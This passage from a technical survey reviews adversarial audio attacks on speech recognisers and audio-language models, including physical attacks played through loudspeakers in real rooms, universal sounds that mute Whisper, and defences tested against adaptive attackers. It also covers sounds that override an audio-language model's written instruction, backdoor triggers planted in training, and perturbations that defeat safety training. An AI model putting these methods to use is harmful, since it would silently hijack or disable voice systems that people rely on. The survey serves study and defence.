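For instance, if $h$ is 1 at no delay and 0.5 at a delay of 800 samples, a recording at 16,000 samples per second gains a half-strength echo after 50 milliseconds. The echo overlaps later parts of the perturbation and changes values that the attacker had tuned.

Convolution consists only of multiplication and addition, so gradients pass through it easily. The difficulty is that the attacker rarely knows the room. The answer is expectation over transformation, with rooms as the random distortions:

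$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{net}}(f(h * (x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

Here $*$ stands for convolution and $H$ is a set of impulse responses. The attacker can record them in real rooms or simulate them from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time (the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB).

Echoes distort the sound, but *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the damage comes from equipment and surroundings that transmit some frequencies better than others. Timing also matters, because the recogniser may divide the played sound into frames at different points than the attacker assumed.

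### From short phrases to real rooms

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made DeepSpeech transcribe four-second clips of music as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, averaged the loss over 615 recorded impulse responses, and added random noise during optimisation. For each of six combinations of music and phrase, they found an example that worked in all ten plays through a loudspeaker half a metre away, and in all ten over FM radio.

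Those success rates are for the best examples from a long selection process. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room. An attacker would need similar access to the room or to one like it. The perturbations were also loud. For "ok google" over a Bach cello suite, the perturbation had almost as much power as the music. A pop song with vocals needed less added sound, probably because the singing already contained useful speech sounds.

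Qin and colleagues used full sentences but tested them only in simulated rooms. Their masked examples had worked every time as audio files but never worked in these rooms. They then optimised new perturbations over 1,000 random simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. The success rate rose to 63%, and to 65% with a higher loudness limit. Adding the masking penalty made 81% of these examples less noticeable, and the success rate was about 50%.

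In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played attacks on Kaldi in real rooms that they had not used during optimisation. They made 20 examples for each setting, played each one five times unless it overloaded the audio format, and counted those that could produce the exact target text. In a laboratory with a short reverberation time, at most five of the 20 did. Fewer worked in ordinary rooms, with two succeeding in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. When furniture or a wall blocked the direct path, the only success was one example played from outside the office through an open door. As the group argues, an attacker needs only one example that works and can choose it from a large batch, but still has to find out which one will work in the victim's room.

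Ettenhofer and colleagues found that their room-trained attacks performed much worse in a real office than in simulation. Word error rates were 26% to 37% in simulated rooms and 95% to 97% in the office, with the microphone only half a metre from the loudspeaker. None of those attacks produced a complete target sentence. The group suspected that the simulation had left out the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

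It remains unclear whether knowing the room helps the attack. When Ettenhofer and colleagues narrowed the simulated reverberation times towards that of the office, the word error rate for one phrase fell from 95% to 75%, and 8.4% of plays succeeded. In *IMPERIO*, attacks on speech recordings worked better with a wide range of rooms (a word error rate of 42%) than with rooms modelled on the real one (65%). The two studies used different recognisers, rooms and equipment.

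### The price of surviving the room

The table compares the main tests. Signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the original sound relative to that of the perturbation, so a lower figure means a louder perturbation. At 0 dB the two have equal power. *IMPERIO* averages this ratio over short segments, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Study | Recogniser and target text | Playback | Attack result | Signal-to-noise ratio | Listening test |
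|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech, two or three words | Loudspeaker at 0.5 m, and FM radio | 100% for selected examples | 0.2 to 13.4 dB | 32–56% noticed something abnormal; nobody heard the phrase |
| Qin and colleagues, without masking | Lingvo, full sentences | Simulated rooms | 63% success | Amplitude cap only | All heard noise |
| Qin and colleagues, with masking | Lingvo, full sentences | Simulated rooms | About 50% success | No amplitude cap | 83% heard noise |
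| Schönherr and colleagues (*IMPERIO*), without masking | Kaldi, any chosen text | Laboratory, about 3 m | 33–42% word error rate; 2 to 5 of 20 exact | 3.2 to 7.7 dB | None |
| Schönherr and colleagues (*IMPERIO*), with masking | Kaldi, any chosen text | Laboratory, about 3 m | 63–70% word error rate; 0 to 2 of 20 exact | 5.5 to 11.5 dB | None |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, with masking | SpeechBrain, four to nine words | Office, 0.5 m | 97% word error rate; none exact | 3.6 dB | Listeners called 6% clean |

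Masking weakened the room-trained attacks in Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms and in the *IMPERIO* laboratory. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' simulation, masking strengthened the attack, lowering the word error rate from 37% to 26%, but the masked perturbations were also much more powerful. Neither the masked nor the unmasked attack worked in the real office.

Masking also hid the added sound much less effectively in room-trained attacks than in attacks delivered as files. In Qin and colleagues' second listening study, people reported noise in 6% of clean recordings and 83% of the masked, room-trained examples. This is probably because the perturbation must be strong enough to overcome a room's echoes and background noise, which makes it harder to keep inaudible. Attacks on cameras, such as printed patches, face a similar problem. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that physical attacks on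 image classifiers need over 16 times as much distortion as digital ones.

The two versions of *Metamorph* show the same trade-off on DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues report 90% success with a clear line of sight for both, at 3 metres for the version tuned for sound quality and at 6 metres for the noisier one.

In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) describe an attack that combines masking with simulated rooms and remains "virtually imperceptible" when played through a speaker. Schönherr and colleagues object in *IMPERIO* that they tested it only in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb echoes. If so, the result shows that the attack works through a loudspeaker and microphone, but whether it works in an ordinary room remains untested.

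The added sound may not need to be inaudible if listeners can explain it innocently. Some of Yakura and Sakuma's listeners compared the altered music to a bad phone connection or birds in the background. Even when listeners could choose from eight phrases, at most 8% of those who heard any given clip picked the hidden one. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes the change to the audio to resemble natural reverberation.

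### Tests on current recognisers

Physical tests of targeted attacks on current recognisers are scarce. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists physical attacks on speech recognisers dated from 2015 to 2023. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports 100% success over the air against commercial voice-controlled devices, using an attack prepared without querying the target. Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) counts this attack among those that people can still hear.

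Protopopov's attack tried to make Wav2Vec2, a speech recogniser released in 2020, produce a chosen transcript. It used more than 700 simulated rooms, and a portable speaker played each resulting recording ten times to a laptop's microphone. The best version succeeded in four of its ten plays, while no play succeeded without room simulation. The best version's perturbation still sounded like noise.

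Protopopov found, unexpectedly, that adding a masking penalty raised the success rate from 0% to 40%. But the run with the penalty lasted 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for the run without it. The longer optimisation could explain the gain, so this is weak evidence against the trade-off seen elsewhere.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger result for an easier goal, making the transcript wrong in any way. The researchers built the attack on Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's recogniser. They used a speech model to convert the recording into features, and altered those rather than adding sound to the recording. A second network then turned the altered features back into speech. The gradient passes through that second network, so the optimiser can search for speech that people understand but the recogniser transcribes wrongly.

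They played 100 altered utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. In a separate test of the digital files, ten listeners judged 86% of altered clips indistinguishable from the originals, and their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%. This suggests that an untargeted attack can be hard to notice and effective through the air, though they did not vary the room, distance or background noise.

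Two other recent papers test related attacks by playing the audio aloud. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) optimises music over recorded impulse responses and plays it to a microphone and an iPhone, but it targets translation models. *GhostWord* (2026) reports an 89.2% attack success rate on Whisper Medium at about 1.5 metres. That attack relies on a trigger planted during training, so the recogniser has already learned to respond to the sound.

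## Attacks on large speech models: one sound for many recordings

Most of the attacks described so far require the attacker to compute a new perturbation for each recording. Some newer speech models are also vulnerable to a universal perturbation, in this case one short sound that the attacker plays before any recording. The best-studied example makes Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI trained on roughly 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, return no transcript.

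### How Whisper writes and stops

Like DeepSpeech, Whisper first measures the strength of different frequencies in the audio, which it processes in 30-second stretches. A neural network called the encoder turns these measurements into a list of features. A second network, the decoder, then writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the features and the tokens written so far to compute a probability for every token in a vocabulary of more than 50,000. In greedy decoding, the program adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the step.

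DeepSpeech, which uses CTC, outputs a symbol for every frame and stops when the frames run out. Whisper's decoder has no such natural end, so its vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of the transcript, and the program stops as soon as the decoder produces it. Other special tokens also stand for no spoken word. In the multilingual versions, every transcript opens with three of them, which mark the start, give the language, and set the task as either transcription or translation into English.

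An attacker can silence Whisper by changing only the first token, whereas making DeepSpeech write a chosen sentence required controlling the symbols across the whole recording.

### The muting attack

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, searched for one sound that makes the end token come first, whatever speech follows. With $a$ for the sound, $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th of $J$ recordings, $\oplus$ for joining two sounds end to end, and $s$ for the opening special tokens, the objective is

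$$\max_{\|a\|_\infty \le 0.02}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)},\, s\big)$$

where $y_1$ is the first token the decoder writes. Summing over many recordings makes the sound universal. The logarithm gives most weight to recordings that the sound does not yet mute. If the end token has probability 0.9 for one recording and 0.001 for another, they add 0.1 and 6.9 to the loss.

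The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. After every gradient step, the program clips each sample to at most 0.02, where 1 is the loudest possible. Raina and colleagues judged from spectrograms that the sound is weaker than typical speech and probably resembles static.

The researchers made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, using 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. They then tested each sound on 2,939 other recordings. The table shows the share of these test recordings for which Whisper wrote nothing.

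| Model size | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 74 million | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Small | 244 million | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 769 million | 99.5% | 97.8% |

A random sound of the same length did not mute any of the recordings. Attacking larger models took longer, from about half an hour on one data-centre graphics card for the tiny models to 8.4 hours for the medium ones. Shortening the sound or lowering its volume generally reduced the attack's success faster for the larger and multilingual models. The group did not test Whisper's large model, which has 1.55 billion parameters.

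The attack failed on only a few recordings, most of them long. With the multilingual medium model, the sound failed to mute about 65 recordings. Their normal transcripts averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the recordings it muted. The attack still cut the average transcript of these longer recordings to 25 words, mainly by making the model leave words out. Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token was to each part of the audio. When the attack succeeded on this model, the token was about 24 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When the attack failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech.

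The sounds worked on three other English collections, muting at least 92% of recordings with every model. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating French, German, Russian or Korean into English. They still muted at least 94% of recordings with the tiny model, but between 10.5% and 50.7% with the medium model, depending on the language. Both the task and the spoken language had changed, so the test does not show which caused the drop.

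### Quieter sounds and partial suppression

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that the sound could be quieter and shorter for the English-only tiny and small models. It still worked down to an amplitude limit of about 0.005, a quarter of the original, and a length of about 0.4 seconds. It worked best at the very start of the recording.

They also tried a looser goal, partial suppression, in which the end token may come a little later. The attacker maximises its average log-probability over the first $T$ tokens:

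$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x,\, y_{<t}\big)$$

With the quieter limit and the original length, this goal worked better on the tiny model even by the stricter measure, producing an empty transcript for 97.9% of recordings, compared with 80.4% for the original objective. On the small model it did so for only 22.5%, compared with 94.8%, but Wong and Shen say that this optimisation had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs, so the evidence that partial suppression works better is weak.

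### Why most attacks fail on another recogniser

A muting sound made for one Whisper model had no effect on models of other sizes. Raina and colleagues recorded a 0% success rate for all six model pairs they report, and Wong and Shen found the same between the tiny and small models, in both directions.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack does not transfer between models because the end token has no real sound. Every recogniser has to link roughly the same sound to the word "boy", but nothing in speech fixes what "end of text" should sound like, so each model may link it to a different sound. They tested this by comparing the vectors that represent tokens inside different models. The end token's position relative to ordinary words often varied more between models than the positions of spoken words did. However, for four of the six pairs of multilingual models, the difference was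 within the range they treated as normal and the attack still did not transfer, so the missing sound is at most part of the explanation.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) had already found that adversarial examples made with gradients almost never transferred, unlike many made for images. They failed to transfer even between two copies of a recogniser trained separately with the same design, data, settings and initial random seed.

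### The effect of self-supervised training

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found an important exception. Many newer recognisers, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, first learn from recordings without transcripts. In this self-supervised stage, the training program hides parts of the audio and the model learns to predict them, or a simplified code for them, from the rest. Engineers then fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of transcribed speech.

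Olivier and colleagues added a perturbation to each of 85 recordings so that two surrogate models, one Wav2Vec2 and one HuBERT, would transcribe the speech as a different sentence. They used a third model to choose the version of each perturbation most likely to transfer to other models. During optimisation they kept dropout on, randomly switching off parts of the surrogates, which made the perturbations less dependent on the surrogates' details. The speech had about 1,000 times the power of the perturbation. They tested the altered recordings on 12 other models.

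| Self-supervised training of the target | Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| On other or more varied data | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| None | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, a looser standard than the exact match Carlini and Wagner required. The highest figure, 80.9%, means the model got roughly four-fifths of the attacker's words right.

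These models differed in many ways, so to isolate the effect of self-supervised training, Olivier and colleagues compared Wav2Vec2 models with and without it. They scored attacks by the percentage of matching characters, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already score 15–20%. Attacks made on well-trained self-supervised models scored 25–47% on other self-supervised models but only 7–11% on models without self-supervised training. Attacks made on models without it scored 2–4% on self-supervised models and 19–23% on each other.

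The models without self-supervised training were also less accurate, which might have explained the difference. The group therefore also tested self-supervised models fine-tuned on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech, which made at least as many transcription errors as the models without self-supervised training. These remained vulnerable as targets but often worked poorly as surrogates, so self-supervised training alone does not guarantee transfer.

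Olivier and colleagues attribute this to how many features two models share. An attack that must produce one exact sentence depends on many details of the surrogate, and it transfers only if the target has learned most of the same details. Because speech is redundant, a recogniser trained only to transcribe can ignore much of the sound, and two such models may rely on different parts of it. A model that has to predict missing audio must learn more of the sound's features, so two of these models should have more in common.

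Two experiments support the first half of this argument. On small colour photographs, the group forced a classifier to produce a chosen ranking of its top labels. As the required ranking grew longer, transfer fell from above 30% to near the 10% expected by chance, while success on the original model stayed above 95%. On speech, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript, and this transferred between small recognisers 18% of the time on average. The second half, that self-supervised models share more features, remains a hypothesis because the group did not measure the overlap. Their first table also suggests that similar training data help attacks transfer.

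### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) built on the idea of shared features by steering perturbations towards low-level acoustic features taken from speech models. This improved transfer across three modern recognisers. Outside transcription, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that inaudible attacks on noise-removal programs did not transfer even between three versions of one program.

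In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked live speech, for which Carlini and Wagner's method was far too slow. Their system listens to the first few seconds, uses a language model to guess the coming words, and generates a perturbation for a three-second stretch of upcoming speech. Generating it takes 0.6 seconds on average. When the perturbation started with no delay, it raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate from 2% to as much as 35.6%. With a more realistic half-second delay, the error rate averaged 19%, compared with 14% for a universal perturbation, so tailoring the sound to the speaker's words helped only modestly.

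Perturbations from the same system transferred between similar recognisers but not to Whisper. Those made for Wav2Vec2 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to at most 19%, while Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues point out that Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT read the raw waveform and label each frame, while Whisper starts from a spectrogram and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged sound.

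The attack of Liao and colleagues, which alters speech features and rebuilds the audio from them, did transfer in the other direction, from Whisper to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. Audio optimised only on Whisper-small produced word error rates of 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on HuBERT and 42% on Wav2Vec2. In the same tests, attacks that added noise to the waveform transferred poorly to HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, which suggests that the choice of features mattered more than the direction of transfer. But rebuilding the speech can change the waveform much more than quiet added noise does, so the perturbation budgets are not equivalent.

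Attacks transfer best when the hidden model is derived from a public one. Companies often fine-tune a public recogniser for their own language and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations on four public models, including Whisper-large-v3-turbo, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Without querying the fine-tuned models, they raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the vulnerability. A fine-tuned model starts from the public model's weights and probably keeps many of its features, which would fit Olivier and colleagues' explanation. The results led Nafez and colleagues to design a training method against such transfer.

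All three 2026 studies tested only attacks meant to make the transcript wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could make a hidden model write a chosen sentence.

### Models that listen and converse

An audio-language model accepts sound as well as text and can answer questions about a recording, translate it or follow spoken instructions. It usually joins a speech encoder to a large language model. Qwen2-Audio, for example, combines the encoder from Whisper large-v3 with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. A small network called the adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model uses for words.

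Every step in this chain is differentiable. If $L$ is the loss on the text the attacker wants, $e$ the encoder's output, $h$ the adapter's output and $a$ the sound, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial e}\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial a}$$

The gradient passes back from the text probabilities through the language model, the adapter and the encoder to each sample of the waveform. Ordinary gradient descent works on sound because an attacker can change it by any small amount, whereas changing written text requires swapping whole tokens.

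In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) used this path to extend the muting attack to Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. They optimised only a sound at the start of the recording and left the models' weights and written instructions unchanged. The table shows how often each model wrote nothing when instructed to transcribe the speech.

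| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The sound that was long enough to work on Whisper failed on the large speech models, which Ma and colleagues attribute to these models' greater size. Granite-Speech resisted the attack better under beam search, partly because its default settings favour longer texts and so make an empty answer less likely.

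A sound can also override the written instruction. When Ma and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, about 81% of its output was normally in French. When they added a 3.2-second sound before the speech, about 96% was in English. This output was an accurate transcript, with a word error rate of 6.3%, compared with 5.2% when they asked for a transcript. When they asked for the speaker's gender, another such sound reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 60.8%, although it was not optimised for that task, because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering.

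A third kind of sound mutes only some speakers. The attacker sets the end token as the target for one group and the normal transcript as the target for everyone else. One version muted 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another muted 85% of English recordings and no French recordings. Such an attack could be hard to notice because the system would keep working for most of the people who test it.

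Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* that perturbations can also overcome the safety training of audio-language models. Like Ma and colleagues, they had full access to the weights of the models they attacked. Ma and colleagues expect similar models to be vulnerable but did not test their sounds on a model whose weights were hidden.

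## Defences for speech systems

Noise or compression often stops the quietest adversarial examples for speech from working, while ordinary speech remains recognisable. Most defences exploit this difference by altering every recording before it reaches the recogniser. Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead. Both approaches can look strong against an attacker who doesn't know about them but much weaker against one who does.

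### Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses the fragility of adversarial perturbations to detect attacks. It transcribes each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a transformation, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set threshold. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered clip as "browse to evil dot com". After WaveGuard reduced the number of bits per sample, the new transcript nearly matched what the speaker had said.

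The researchers tried five transformations. Three simple ones use fewer bits, lower the sampling rate, or weaken very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only how strong each broad frequency band is over time and estimates a new waveform from that. Linear predictive coding fits a simple model of the vocal tract to each 25-millisecond window and passes random noise through the model.

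The detector's accuracy against attackers who did not know about it was 95% to 100% for targeted attacks and 83% to 92% for an untargeted universal perturbation. It adds a transformation and a second transcription. The transformation took at most 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe a clip.

An attacker who knows about the detector can make both transcripts say the same wrong thing. With $g$ for the transformation and $t$ for the target sentence, the attacker solves

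$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell(g(x+\delta),\,t)$$

Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech. The table shows the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, and the detector's accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Transformation | Perturbation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 50% |
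| Fewer bits | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | −16.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel inversion, louder attack | −15.1 dB | 50% |

Filtering forced the attacker to make the perturbation only about one decibel louder. The two methods that rebuild the speech were much harder to evade. The perturbation had to be over 25 times as large as the one needed against an undefended recogniser, and people could clearly hear it. An earlier detector, which compared the transcript of a recording's first part with the start of the full transcript, did worse. Tramèr and colleagues fooled it every time by including partial recordings in the attacker's loss.

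Wong and Shen suggest defending against the sounds that mute Whisper with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. In tests by Liao and colleagues, such a filter cut the word error rate of Whisper-small under a muting attack from 99.5% to 7.5%. But Liao and colleagues had optimised the sound without the filter, so the result is only weak evidence that the filter would work against an attacker who includes it in the optimisation.

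### Rebuilding the speech with a neural network

A vocoder is a network that generates speech from a description of its frequencies. Żelasko and colleagues passed audio through one before DeepSpeech 2, a later version of DeepSpeech, transcribed it. This raised the word error rate on clean speech from 10.9% to 14.1%, but lowered it from 102% to 48% under Qin and colleagues' masked attack. The attacker's sentence no longer appeared in the output.

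That attacker did not know about the vocoder. The group tested another who did, using a recogniser they had also trained on noisy speech. Passing the gradient through the vocoder raised the error rate from 37% to 98%. However, the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence was still 93%, so the attack ruined the transcript without controlling it. The attack ran for only 125 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used up to 5,000, so an attacker who ran more steps might have succeeded.

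Another way to rebuild speech is diffusion purification, which adds noise and then removes it step by step with a generative network. Nafez and colleagues tested it on a version of Whisper-medium fine-tuned for Portuguese. Against attacks made without knowledge of the purifier, it lowered the word error rate from 84% to 54%, but it raised the rate on clean speech from 12.5% to 29.4%. Few services would accept that increase, since most of their users are not attackers.

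### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech for storage or transmission. An encoder turns the waveform into lists of numbers, and the codec replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned table, called a codebook. A second codebook approximates the error left by the first, a third approximates the error that still remains, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the sound. If the codec uses only a few codebooks, it discards fine detail, perhaps including the adversarial perturbation, but with many it keeps both.

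*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs as defences for Whisper-base and Wav2Vec2 by passing the audio through a codec before recognition. The first attack was untargeted and made without knowledge of the codec, with a perturbation that peaked at −60 dB relative to the speech. It raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. The neural codecs reduced the rate to between 9% and 11%, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus each reduced it to about 19%.

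A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so an attacker who knows about the codec gets a gradient of zero. The usual workaround is Athalye and colleagues' substitute gradient, which treats the codec as if it changed nothing. When an informed attacker used this method with a limit five times as high as the uninformed attacker's, Whisper's word error rate was about 7%. The uninformed attacker had done more damage, which suggests a failing attack rather than a strong defence. Prescott and colleagues confirmed that the informed attacker's loss had barely changed.

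They then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all entries while computing the attack. For a list $r$ and codebook entries $e_j$, the weights are

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ brings the average closer to a hard choice. Suppose the entries are the single numbers 0 and 1, and $r$ is 0.40. The codec outputs 0, and still outputs 0 if $r$ rises to 0.41. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the weighted average rises from 0.119 to 0.142, so the attacker has a slope to follow. The attack lowers $\tau$ as it proceeds, and the researchers tested the result on the unmodified codec.

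This attack caused far more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against the uninformed attacker, but that advantage largely disappeared, so the earlier test is a poor basis for choosing the number of codebooks. The researchers did not tune $\tau$ for each codec, so stronger attacks may exist. Adding a codec requires an extra pass through another network but no retraining of the recogniser.

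### Smoothing when the output is a sentence

Randomised smoothing adds enough random noise to the input to mask the perturbation. For an image classifier, the defender labels many noisy copies of the picture and takes the most common label. If two inputs differ by much less than the noise, their noisy copies are nearly indistinguishable, so the most common label should be the same for both.

Voting on the transcripts of several noisy copies of a recording rarely produces a winner when the outputs are whole sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. Żelasko and colleagues had avoided the problem by transcribing a single noisy copy, which limits how much noise the defender can add.

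Olivier and Raj combined transcripts by voting on each word, using ROVER, a 1997 tool for combining the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts in time and picks the most common word at each position. For example, this vote recovers "turn the light on" from "burn the light on", "turn a light on" and "turn the night on", although it matches none of the three.

In the stronger version of the defence, the speech had only about 5 to 13 times the power of the added noise. On clean recordings, this noise raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate from 9.7% to 63%. Fine-tuning on noisy speech reduced the error rate to 16%, and voting over 16 copies reduced it to 12%.

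In the main tests, the attacker knew about the defence and averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies. The table shows word error rates on 100 recordings under untargeted attacks at different signal-to-noise ratios.

| | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, fine-tuning and voting | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% |

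Removing the vote barely changed the error rates under attack (34% to 35% for the quietest attack), but it raised the error rate on clean speech from 14% to 19%. So the noise and fine-tuning provided nearly all the protection, and voting mainly reduced the errors they added to ordinary transcription.

A targeted attack could still produce almost all of the attacker's sentence, but its noise had to be about nine times larger in amplitude, which made it easily audible and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 27 dB to 8 dB. The 16 copies fit into one batch on a graphics card, but voting time grows faster than the number of copies and becomes impractical beyond about 50 copies.

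Smoothing can in principle be a certified defence. Olivier and Raj prove that if a noisy copy's transcript stays within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability $p$ above one half, it will still do so more than half the time after any perturbation of Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Estimating $p$ well enough takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per recording, which they could not afford.

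Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee would be narrow. With $\sigma$ at 0.02 and $p$ at 99%, $R$ is about 0.047 for the whole recording. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples, so a perturbation spread evenly over them could average only 0.00012 per sample, less than a hundredth of the added noise. All the attacks in the table use much louder perturbations.

### Training recognisers on attacked speech

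Training on large amounts of ordinary speech does not replace adversarial training. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper handled white noise much better than a similar recogniser trained on less speech, but untargeted perturbations at 40 dB added 35 to 89 percentage points to Whisper's word error rate.

In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained a small recogniser on speech perturbed both to raise its ordinary loss and to move its output away from its output for clean speech. Under a white-box attack of 100 steps, the word error rate was 35.4%, compared with 75.6% without adversarial training, and the rate on clean speech stayed at about 29%. However, the perturbation limit was only 0.00004 on a waveform scaled between −1 and 1, which is barely more than one step of 16-bit audio.

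Nafez and colleagues tested much larger models and louder perturbations, at 27 dB. Their method, TransferBreaker, is for companies that fine-tune a public recogniser and keep the result private. It trains the private model on attacks against the public model and on attacks that combine both models' gradients. It also keeps the private model's internal features for attacked speech close to the public model's features for clean speech.

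| Training | Clean speech | Attack made on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

These are average word error rates over four models and three languages. The method is slow to train but adds no computation to transcription. Training Whisper-medium for one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours on a consumer graphics card, compared with 2.9 hours for standard adversarial training and 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

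The researchers also measured how the protection shrinks as the attacker learns more. The next table covers Whisper-medium and Wav2Vec2 models in Polish and Portuguese, all trained with TransferBreaker. These models had word error rates of 12% to 24% on clean speech.

| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| The public model | 22–33% |
| The training method and other speech data, to build a surrogate | 41–49% |
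| The training method and the same data | 45–53% |
| The private model itself | 55–61% |

In the last case, standard adversarial training matched TransferBreaker to within 0.6 percentage points. Against surrogates built with other data, it averaged 45.0%, compared with 43.1% for TransferBreaker, but this gap is small given that the experiments were not repeated. The large gain therefore applies only against an attacker who has just the public model.

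### An attack that resynthesises the voice

Every perturbation in those training sets was a small change to the waveform. Liao and colleagues searched elsewhere, in the attack that alters speech features and turns them back into sound. With $E$ for the network that extracts the features and $V$ for the vocoder, the adversarial example is

$$x' = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

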